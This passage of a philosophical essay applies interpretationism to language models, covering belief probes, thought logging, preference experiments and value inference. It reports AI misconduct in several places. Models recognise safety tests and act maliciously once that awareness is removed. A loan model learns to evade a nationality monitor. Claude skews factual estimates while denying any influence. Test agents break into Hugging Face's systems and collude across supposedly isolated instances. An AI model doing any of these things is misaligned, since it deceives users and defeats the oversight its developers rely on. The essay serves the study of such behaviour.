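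One of DeVita's examples is Anthropic's claim that its models have "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with a certain emotion. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what emotions are, so he thinks the phrase makes the models harder to understand. He says the same about belief and desire. He also objects to quasi-beliefs, which he considers psychological in name only. A model might have complex states with no human equivalent, and someone who looked only for quasi-beliefs could miss them.

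DeVita's vacuum cleaner is a weak example, because Dennett would say that we can predict its behaviour just as well from its design. DeVita also assumes that a belief must be more than a state that explains behaviour, which interpretationists deny. His worry about states with no human equivalent is more serious. An interpreter who looks only for beliefs and desires will describe everything she finds in those terms, even where they fit badly.

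DeVita proposes describing models with "cognitive graphs", which use no psychological terms. In a K-state, his replacement for knowledge, a query leads to relevant items in a store of information, and these lead to an output. A B-state, which replaces belief, adds a number between 0 and 1 for how certain the output is. A D-state, which replaces desire, ranks the possible outputs by how well they serve a goal.

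These descriptions are neutral, but they also fit a library catalogue, which takes a query, consults a store of information and produces an output. The graph for a K-state doesn't distinguish the catalogue from a model that can answer follow-up questions and correct its mistakes. A B-state's number also needs some connection to what the system does, like the one Smolin and Wilder found between strong models' stated probabilities and their decisions. If we added all such connections to the graph, it would begin to resemble an interpretationist's account of belief.

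### A log of thoughts

If behaviour leaves it unclear what a model believes, researchers can also look inside the network. They need what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which means finding out which claims a system accepts, wants to be true or is merely considering. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model with active concepts of killing and humans might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if it represents a war, we need to know whether it believes the war has started or has the goal of starting one.

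Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which one system would record another's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. His simple example is a chess program whose log contains, in order, the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. He suggests recording only the thoughts that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

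Interpreting a network from its internal computation is closer to Lewis's version of radical interpretation than to Davidson's, because Lewis allowed himself all the physical facts about the person being interpreted. Researchers can't get all those facts about a person, but they can record nearly everything a network computes. They still need a theory to determine which beliefs those facts amount to. Chalmers says most such theories are based on what information a state carries, what the system uses it for, or both.

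In the Othello experiment, a probe could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, but this didn't prove that the model used that information. Researchers therefore changed the activity to represent a white disc in place of a black one, and the model's next moves suited the altered board. They could check every answer the probe gave because Othello has simple rules and a known board. Training a probe is much harder when nobody knows the answers to the questions, and Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

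### When an internal state counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly represent true claims as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the model's representations should fit together. If it represents a claim as true, it should represent the claim's negation as false.
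- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way on different subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on chemistry.
- Use: the state should affect what the model says and does.

Coherence is a demanding test in practice. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Some failed when the researchers added "not" to the statements. Those probes had probably picked up something that often goes with truth, such as how commonly people make a claim.

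Accuracy and coherence closely resemble the two parts of the principle of charity, so researchers still use the interpreter's standards even when they can inspect the whole network. None of the conditions requires perfection, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to find words that a model is ready to say but may never say. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a vector for each token, and the model uses the vectors in the last layer to choose its next word. The researchers calculated how a small change to an earlier vector would affect the last layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They then averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

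J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. If you multiply an earlier vector by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step, you get a list of the words that the vector tends to make the model output. The average matters because a vector might lead to a word in one context for reasons unrelated to what it generally represents. This method is called the Jacobian lens, and the representations it picks out are called the J-space.

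When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, while the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". According to a summary by Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

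These results bear on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, because the same representation contributes to many different answers. They bear less on accuracy and coherence, because "France" isn't true or false, and a list of words doesn't show whether the model accepts a claim, rejects it or is only considering it. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. And since the model can recall simple facts without the J-space, most of its standing beliefs, if it has any, must be somewhere else, and the lens shows at best parts of what the model is thinking at the time.

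A pure interpretationist, for whom behaviour is enough, can still use this evidence, because it may point to beliefs that observers would miss, as they would miss those of Byrne's walker. If the lens shows "rabbit" when the model never mentions one, she has some evidence of what the model would have said if asked. But the lens shows what a vector tends to do on average, and this conversation may be an exception. She can check by restoring the conversation and asking, although the question might itself introduce the idea of a rabbit.

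Gurnee and colleagues report that in some safety tests, the lens found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. For a pure interpretationist, this is evidence that the model had believed it was in a test, because that belief helps explain both its original behaviour and the change. If removing the representations had made no difference to anything the model said or did, she would have no reason to attribute the belief. Robert Williams would also want to know whether the representation behind "fake" played the belief role, because he thinks Block's machine could behave perfectly and still have no beliefs.

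### More than one good log

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, argues that indeterminacy is a problem for thought logging. If several interpretations of a system are equally good, the log's contents will depend partly on choices the interpreter made in advance. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter rules that leave only one interpretation.

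Chalmers's chess log could fit more than one set of beliefs and desires. The program may want to win and think that moving the queen will do it, or it may want to play as a grandmaster would and think that a grandmaster would move the queen. If grandmasters always made the move most likely to win, the program would play the same moves in either case. Evidence from inside the network might help, for example if the program calculated its chances of winning without using records of past games. But someone has to interpret the internal states, and more than one interpretation might fit them too.

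Davidson would probably not have been troubled by there being more than one good interpretation, because a log could be limited to what they all share, such as that the program expects the queen move to be good. Such a log would be enough for many purposes, but not if the interpretations differed on whether the program was trying to deceive its opponent.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a more practical definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. An internal representation of the belief might be enough to show that the system has it, but they don't require one. They give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" he is using one tool when he is using another, and corrects his prompt accordingly, without needing a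 theory of belief.

Smith and colleagues also accept that there may be no single correct attribution. Someone who arrives at work without his keycard and says that he left it at home might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the bedroom. Several of these beliefs could predict the same behaviour, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a deeper fact about which one he has. They think this limits how precise an attribution can be but doesn't make it useless. Under their definition, Block's machine would have beliefs, but the definition is meant for researchers who need to predict real systems.

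We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer what it believes from what it does. This is harder with a language model, because we may be unsure of both what it believes and what it wants.

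## What can be inferred about a model's values from what it says and does

If you ask a chatbot what it values, it will probably mention honesty and helping people. Its answer tells you what it values only if its words have their usual meanings, it is sincere, and it is right about itself. The first assumption is fairly safe for a model that learned from English text. The other two are less safe, because developers train models to describe themselves as having these values. A model might therefore say it values honesty even if honesty has no effect on anything else it does.

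Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model values honesty, and that it would say it does 99 per cent of the time if this were true and 95 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the model say so should raise our estimate only to 51 per cent. We would learn more from a statement that its training had discouraged, such as that it would rather a user lost money than its developer did. When a friend says she values honesty, we trust her partly because we have seen her admit her mistakes. We likewise need to look at what a model does, although its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its values.

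### Four explanations of one recommendation

Nadia has £100 to give to either charity X, which digs wells, or charity Y, which pays for cataract operations. She tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards X and asks which would do more good. The chatbot recommends X. It may want to do the most good and believe that X does more. It may want Nadia's approval and believe that recommending X will please her. Or it may be portraying an adviser and believe that such an adviser would recommend X.

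Suppose that getting what it wants has a utility of 1 and failing to get it has a utility of 0. Suppose also that the relevant credence is 0.7, whether this is its credence that X does more good, that Nadia would prefer to hear X, or that the adviser would choose X. On all three explanations,

expected utility of recommending X = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and the expected utility of recommending Y is 0.3. So even if we knew exactly how strongly the chatbot preferred to recommend X, we couldn't tell which explanation was right. If it wanted approval, it might be almost certain that Y did more good.

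There is also a fourth explanation, on which the chatbot wants to do the most good and treats Nadia's opinion as evidence. Suppose its credence that X did more good was only 0.4 before she mentioned her opinion, and it thinks she would be 3.5 times as likely to favour X if X really were better. Its new credence should be

(0.4 × 3.5) / (0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6) = 0.7

The chatbot would recommend Y to somebody with no opinion and X to Nadia. We would be wrong about it if we assumed that every change towards a user's opinion was flattery.

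An interpreter can restore the conversation and change one thing at a time:

| What the chatbot wants | Nadia favours Y | Nadia favours X for its logo | Nadia favours X, but a good trial supports Y | Nadia favours X but will never learn where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To do good, ignoring her opinion | X | X | Y | X |
| To do good, using her opinion as evidence | Y | Y | Y | X |
| Her approval | Y | X | X | No preference |

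The logo change best separates the last two rows, because it gives Nadia a preference that isn't evidence about the charities. But a chatbot that wanted approval might think Nadia would respect it more for ignoring the logo. The interpreter could protect any of these explanations from a failed prediction by changing the beliefs attributed to the chatbot. The interpreter therefore needs to run several tests and explain all the results with the same beliefs.

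The adviser has no row because the predictions depend on what kind of adviser it is. If the chatbot is portraying an honest expert, it will recommend whatever a chatbot that wanted to do good would recommend. To distinguish portraying such an expert from wanting to do good, an interpreter could give the chatbot a job in which nobody wants advice, such as writing a program that divides up a donation budget. If the chatbot still sent the money where it thought it would do the most good, the value would not be limited to its role as an adviser. If it behaved like the honest expert in every situation, an interpretationist would have no reason to deny that it wanted to do good.

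Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models had consistent preferences that reliably predicted their advice, including advice about donations. Such advice therefore seems to depend partly on the model and not only on what the user wants to hear. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), people who discussed a donation with an adviser judged a language model's advice to be moderately more sycophantic than a human's (by 0.63 standard deviations), meaning that it agreed more with their first opinion and reassured them more. We can't tell from these judgements whether a model agreed with people to please them or because it took their opinions as evidence.

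### Charity about values

Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a speaker is largely right about his surroundings. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson argues that she also has to find the speaker's values largely like her own. She can discover which sentences the speaker would like to be true before she understands them. But if he might want anything, she couldn't use these preferences to work out what the sentences mean. So she assumes that he mostly wants what she would want in his place, such as to be warm when it is freezing.

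The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he can't say what is good about having it, we begin to doubt that we have understood him. But if he says it is for a bird that builds its nest from mud, we understand him, even if we don't care about birds.

Davidson allows for disagreement about values. Two people can argue about whether their town should build a museum or a swimming pool because they agree on much else, including that health and pleasure are good. In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), he concludes that value judgements can be true or false, because people who disagree about one must share enough values to be disagreeing about the same thing.

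It may seem unsafe to assume that a model shares its interpreter's values when developers have trained it to sound agreeable. People tend to reward replies they like, so the model may appear to share those values whatever its own are. Ana and Ben, who disagree about the high street, could each come away thinking that the chatbot agreed with them. If they talked to the same subject, at least one of them would be wrong.

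Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter to find values she can understand, but they need not be admirable. The principle applies even to confidence tricksters, who also sound agreeable. A trickster who seems to share his victim's love of opera may only want her money, and anyone who knew everything he did would easily understand that motive. Wanting approval is as familiar a human desire as wanting to help, so charity alone gives the interpreter no reason to prefer the kinder explanation of the advice to Nadia.

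The two parts of charity can also conflict. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas (2017), in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, note that an interpreter can sometimes interpret a speaker as rational only by attributing beliefs very different from the interpreter's own. Likewise, if a model's choices made sense only on the assumption that it wanted something no human wants, an interpreter who cared about coherence should attribute that desire to it. This is more likely with a model than with a person, because we guess a stranger's desires partly from needs we share, such as food, warmth and rest, which a model doesn't have.

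### Fitting a scale of values to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to discover models' values without assuming that those values resembled human ones. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, the model receiving a kayak, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a scale of utilities that would explain the answers.

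Ramsey's method requires exact indifference, but this one allows for inconsistent answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve up to that point. If the averages differ by 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 69 per cent of the time.

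The scale fitted larger models better. Their preferences were also more consistent, and for the largest models the chance of finding a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save if a particular museum caught fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than more A-or-B answers would be, because the utilities predicted a kind of response they had not been fitted to.

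Their most disturbing results came from comparing numbers of lives. They fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people, and used the curves to work out how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. According to these calculations, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such preferences if someone asked about them directly.

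A high exchange rate, such as ten to one, can mean that a model strongly prefers one country, or that it isn't very sensitive to how many people are involved. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. When d is 1.15, the rate is about ten to one if a is 0.5, but only about three to one if a is 1.

The choices also depend on the model's beliefs. The prompt describes each option as an observation about the state of the world, so a model could be choosing the more welcome news. Someone who thought people in one country were less likely to get help from elsewhere might be more pleased to hear they had been saved, without thinking their lives were worth more.

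### Allowing a model to have no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which required the model to favour one country in each pair, it favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a fifth point in the middle for "No preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

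They also asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural style. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters significantly changed their ratings for three of the six kinds of stylistic difference.

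Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, added spelling mistakes, relabelled the options and surrounded the questions with long software logs, and GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. But every version still made the model choose one of two options. So its preferences were stable under many changes to the question, but not when it could decline to express a preference.

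One explanation is that GPT-4o valued all the lives equally and chose between them arbitrarily, as you might always take the left of two identical cups. This would explain a consistent order, but not why a model would choose one Japanese life over five American ones, since somebody who didn't care about nationality would save the five. The two papers also measured preferences differently, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Another explanation is that training had taught the model to answer "No preference" to questions like this, even if its other answers might suggest a preference.

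An interpretationist has to explain both sets of answers. One explanation is that GPT-4o followed a rule of treating people equally when it could, and had weaker inclinations that showed only when it couldn't. This would predict both sets of answers, but it would give us little reason to expect an agent to sacrifice Americans if it could save everyone or ask for instructions. To find out whether it would, we would need to see what it did in such situations.

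### Stated values and difficult choices

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which we infer from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles a model endorses with the decisions it makes in detailed situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the size of the difference between the two depends on which answers the model is allowed to give.

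One study ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. The first ranking came from asking the model which of two values mattered more, and the second from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where different actions favoured different values. The study then measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

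When models had to choose every time, the match between the two rankings varied greatly between models. When they could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the general questions, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the rankings matched much better. For one large version of Llama, the match rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. More capable models also tended to have better matches under these conditions. But when models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas as well, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them.

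That last result doesn't show that the models had no values. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that there was little left to rank. If you asked a friend whether honesty mattered more than privacy, she might sensibly say "it depends." Her values might still show in what she thought it depended on, such as whether a secret could hurt somebody. You would need to know these conditions to predict what she would do, and a ranking of 16 words leaves them out.

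The models that had to choose in both cases resemble a person who feels obliged to answer every survey question. Removing their weaker preferences left rankings that better predicted their choices, so an interpreter can reasonably attribute some of the stronger preferences to the more capable models. But when Mahajan and colleagues reminded models of their stated rankings before giving them the dilemmas, the models' choices often matched those rankings less well. If reminding a person of her principles moved her choices further from them, we would doubt that the principles had been guiding her.

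Moves in a strategic game have consequences for another player, at least within the game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that models expressed in answers to questions with those inferred from such games. The models seemed to care more about the environment and about what their partner received in their answers than in the games. They showed almost no concern about inequality in either. A player's moves may also be less generous than her values because she expects her partner to cheat or has miscalculated.

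Smolin and Wilder had avoided this problem by telling models which mistakes were worse. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues instead try to infer how bad a model itself considers each mistake. They ask for its probabilities and its decisions, then calculate how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other to best explain those decisions. For example, a model that treats patients even when it thinks their risk is low is acting as if missing an illness were much worse than treating someone healthy. An interpreter could then compare this with what the model says about the two mistakes. The method depends on the stated probabilities being close to the model's real beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder's results support that assumption for the strongest models.

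### Whether a model works harder for what it prefers

People usually try harder to get things they want more. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do too in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure seven models' preferences among religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average.

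They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompts described each task as a competition and said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked highly and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models, which were not told about the outcomes, judged which piece was better.

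The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told the models that the competition was important and they must do well, the resulting work won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell the difference.

One interpretation is that the models' rankings weren't desires. On most accounts, including interpretationism, a desire helps to explain what someone does, and these rankings explained only how the models answered more questions about their preferences. Alternatively, the models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. In an online discussion called *do llms have desires*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to present a model with a realistic scenario in which lives depend on its essay. But the models didn't ignore consequences altogether. They wrote worse when winning would fund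 something harmful, and that work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no stated consequence.

Or the models may also have wanted to do every job properly. A translator who would rather her fee went to a hospital than a golf club will probably translate just as well for either, but might do a poor job for a gang. Someone interpreting her behaviour can't infer from her equally good work that she has no preference between hospitals and golf clubs.

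Experiments with agents have given mixed results. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agent tasks. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a small exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A transfer brings about the preferred outcome directly, whereas a good essay does so only if it wins a competition and the sponsor pays. This may explain why the results differ, but testing it would take an experiment that varied only how directly the task leads to the outcome.

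### Values in the answers to factual questions

In their main experiments, Betley and colleagues tested whether models' values influenced answers that should not depend on them. In one, they asked models how many spots there are on all the giraffes in the world, and told them to be as accurate as possible. The user also mentioned a bet that would make him donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version reversed the two causes. The number of spots is the same in both versions, so a difference between the answers can't come from a belief about giraffes.

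Most of the models gave different answers. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then went down to 52.6, 48 and 41 million before answering 36 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, it called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed. Some other models, including versions of Qwen, wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

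If the models wanted the good cause to get the money, that would explain why their estimates moved in both directions. But the user presumably wanted this too, so the models could have been trying to please him, and one Qwen model's reasoning mentioned that he wanted the donation. Nadia's chatbot presented the same difficulty. To tell these explanations apart, an interpreter could change the story so that the user wants the bad cause to get the money.

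Another of their experiments is harder to explain by a desire to please. A user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely it was that the AI bubble would burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was OpenAI. The user had money at stake in both cases, and the question about the industry was the same. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and one of Google's was slightly biased against Google.

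This supports attributing to Claude models some preference for Anthropic, at least in conversations like these. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models would pursue it elsewhere, and they say that many of the biases are small. They also point out that OpenAI's models may have given unbiased answers either because they had no preference for their developer or because they kept one out of their answers.

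The experiments are also a reason to be careful with models' descriptions of themselves. When Claude said it was giving its honest estimate, it might have been lying or wrong about what was affecting its answer. People are often wrong in this way, for instance when they judge a friend's work too kindly without realizing it. If Claude could correctly predict how reversing the causes would change its answer, lying would be the more likely explanation.

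### Whether training gives models values or only habits

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that current training gives models only shallow dispositions. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict, and people exploit this by presenting a harmful request so that refusing it seems unhelpful. Millière thinks humans can resist such tricks because they can notice when their values conflict and work out what to do. He thinks models can't reliably do this, even when they reason before answering.

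Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely.

One example is a model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or it may just have had a habit of writing critically about those nationalities. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the monitor now checks for critical language. The model should change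 its method if it was trying to fool the monitor, and keep writing critically if it only had the habit.

An interpretationist can reply to Millière that some values are deeper than others, and that people's values also fail under pressure. In an experiment the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give someone what they thought were electric shocks, up to the highest level on the machine. Many of them were visibly distressed, and we still think they objected to hurting people, because that objection explains their distress and much of what they did in the rest of their lives. Similarly, when an attack makes a model do something harmful, a value has failed to predict its behaviour in that case, but the value may still predict what it does elsewhere.

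The reply is stronger if a model's values affect its behavior in situations that its training didn't cover. Presumably nobody trained Claude to adjust its estimates of giraffe spots for a good cause. Such an adjustment could come from a general preference for good outcomes, but not from a habit of refusing certain requests.

But Millière could use the same example. Claude's aims of being accurate and benefiting a good cause conflicted. A person who noticed the conflict might have told the user about it, or made an estimate before looking at the terms of the bet. Claude repeatedly said it would ignore the bet and then moved its estimate to the winning side. So it may have had a value that applied widely and still have been bad at handling conflicts between values. An interpreter could then predict many of its ordinary choices, but should be much less confident about what it will do when its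 aims conflict.

### The motive for a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

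Wanting the answers and wanting to understand the scoring would each explain why agents in a test broke into something connected with it. To choose between these motives, an interpreter has to ask what else each would lead the agents to do. If they wanted the answers, they should look for them first and lose interest once they had them. If they wanted to understand the scoring, they should examine how marks were awarded and continue even if they found the answers.

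METR could compare the agents' actions with their written reasoning and their messages to each other. The messages are better evidence of a motive than what a chatbot tells a user about its values, because agents working together need to tell each other what they are looking for. If they gave a false aim, the others would search for the wrong thing. But we shouldn't treat the 700 agents as independent sources, because they could read each other's messages and one agent's explanation may have spread to many others.

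Even if METR was right that the agents wanted to understand the scoring, they may have wanted this for a further reason, such as to get a higher mark, to find out what the task required, or to check whether the test was fair. Similarly, Davidson's cook added sage because he wanted the stew to taste better, but he may have wanted that to please his guests or to enjoy his own dinner. The agents' further reason would affect what we expected them to do next. If they wanted a higher mark, they might lose interest in the scoring on a test without marks, but if they wanted to know what the task required, clearer instructions might have the same effect.

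Evidence of this kind may become harder to get. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. An interpreter shouldn't rely on the reasoning alone anyway, since Betley and colleagues' results show that a model's reasoning can include false denials that something influenced its answer. With a chatbot, she can rerun the conversation with one detail changed, as with Nadia's opinion of the charities. To see what agents that broke into a real company would do if the scoring were different, she would have to use a simulation, because she can't let them break in again. She would then need to know whether the agents believed the simulation was real.
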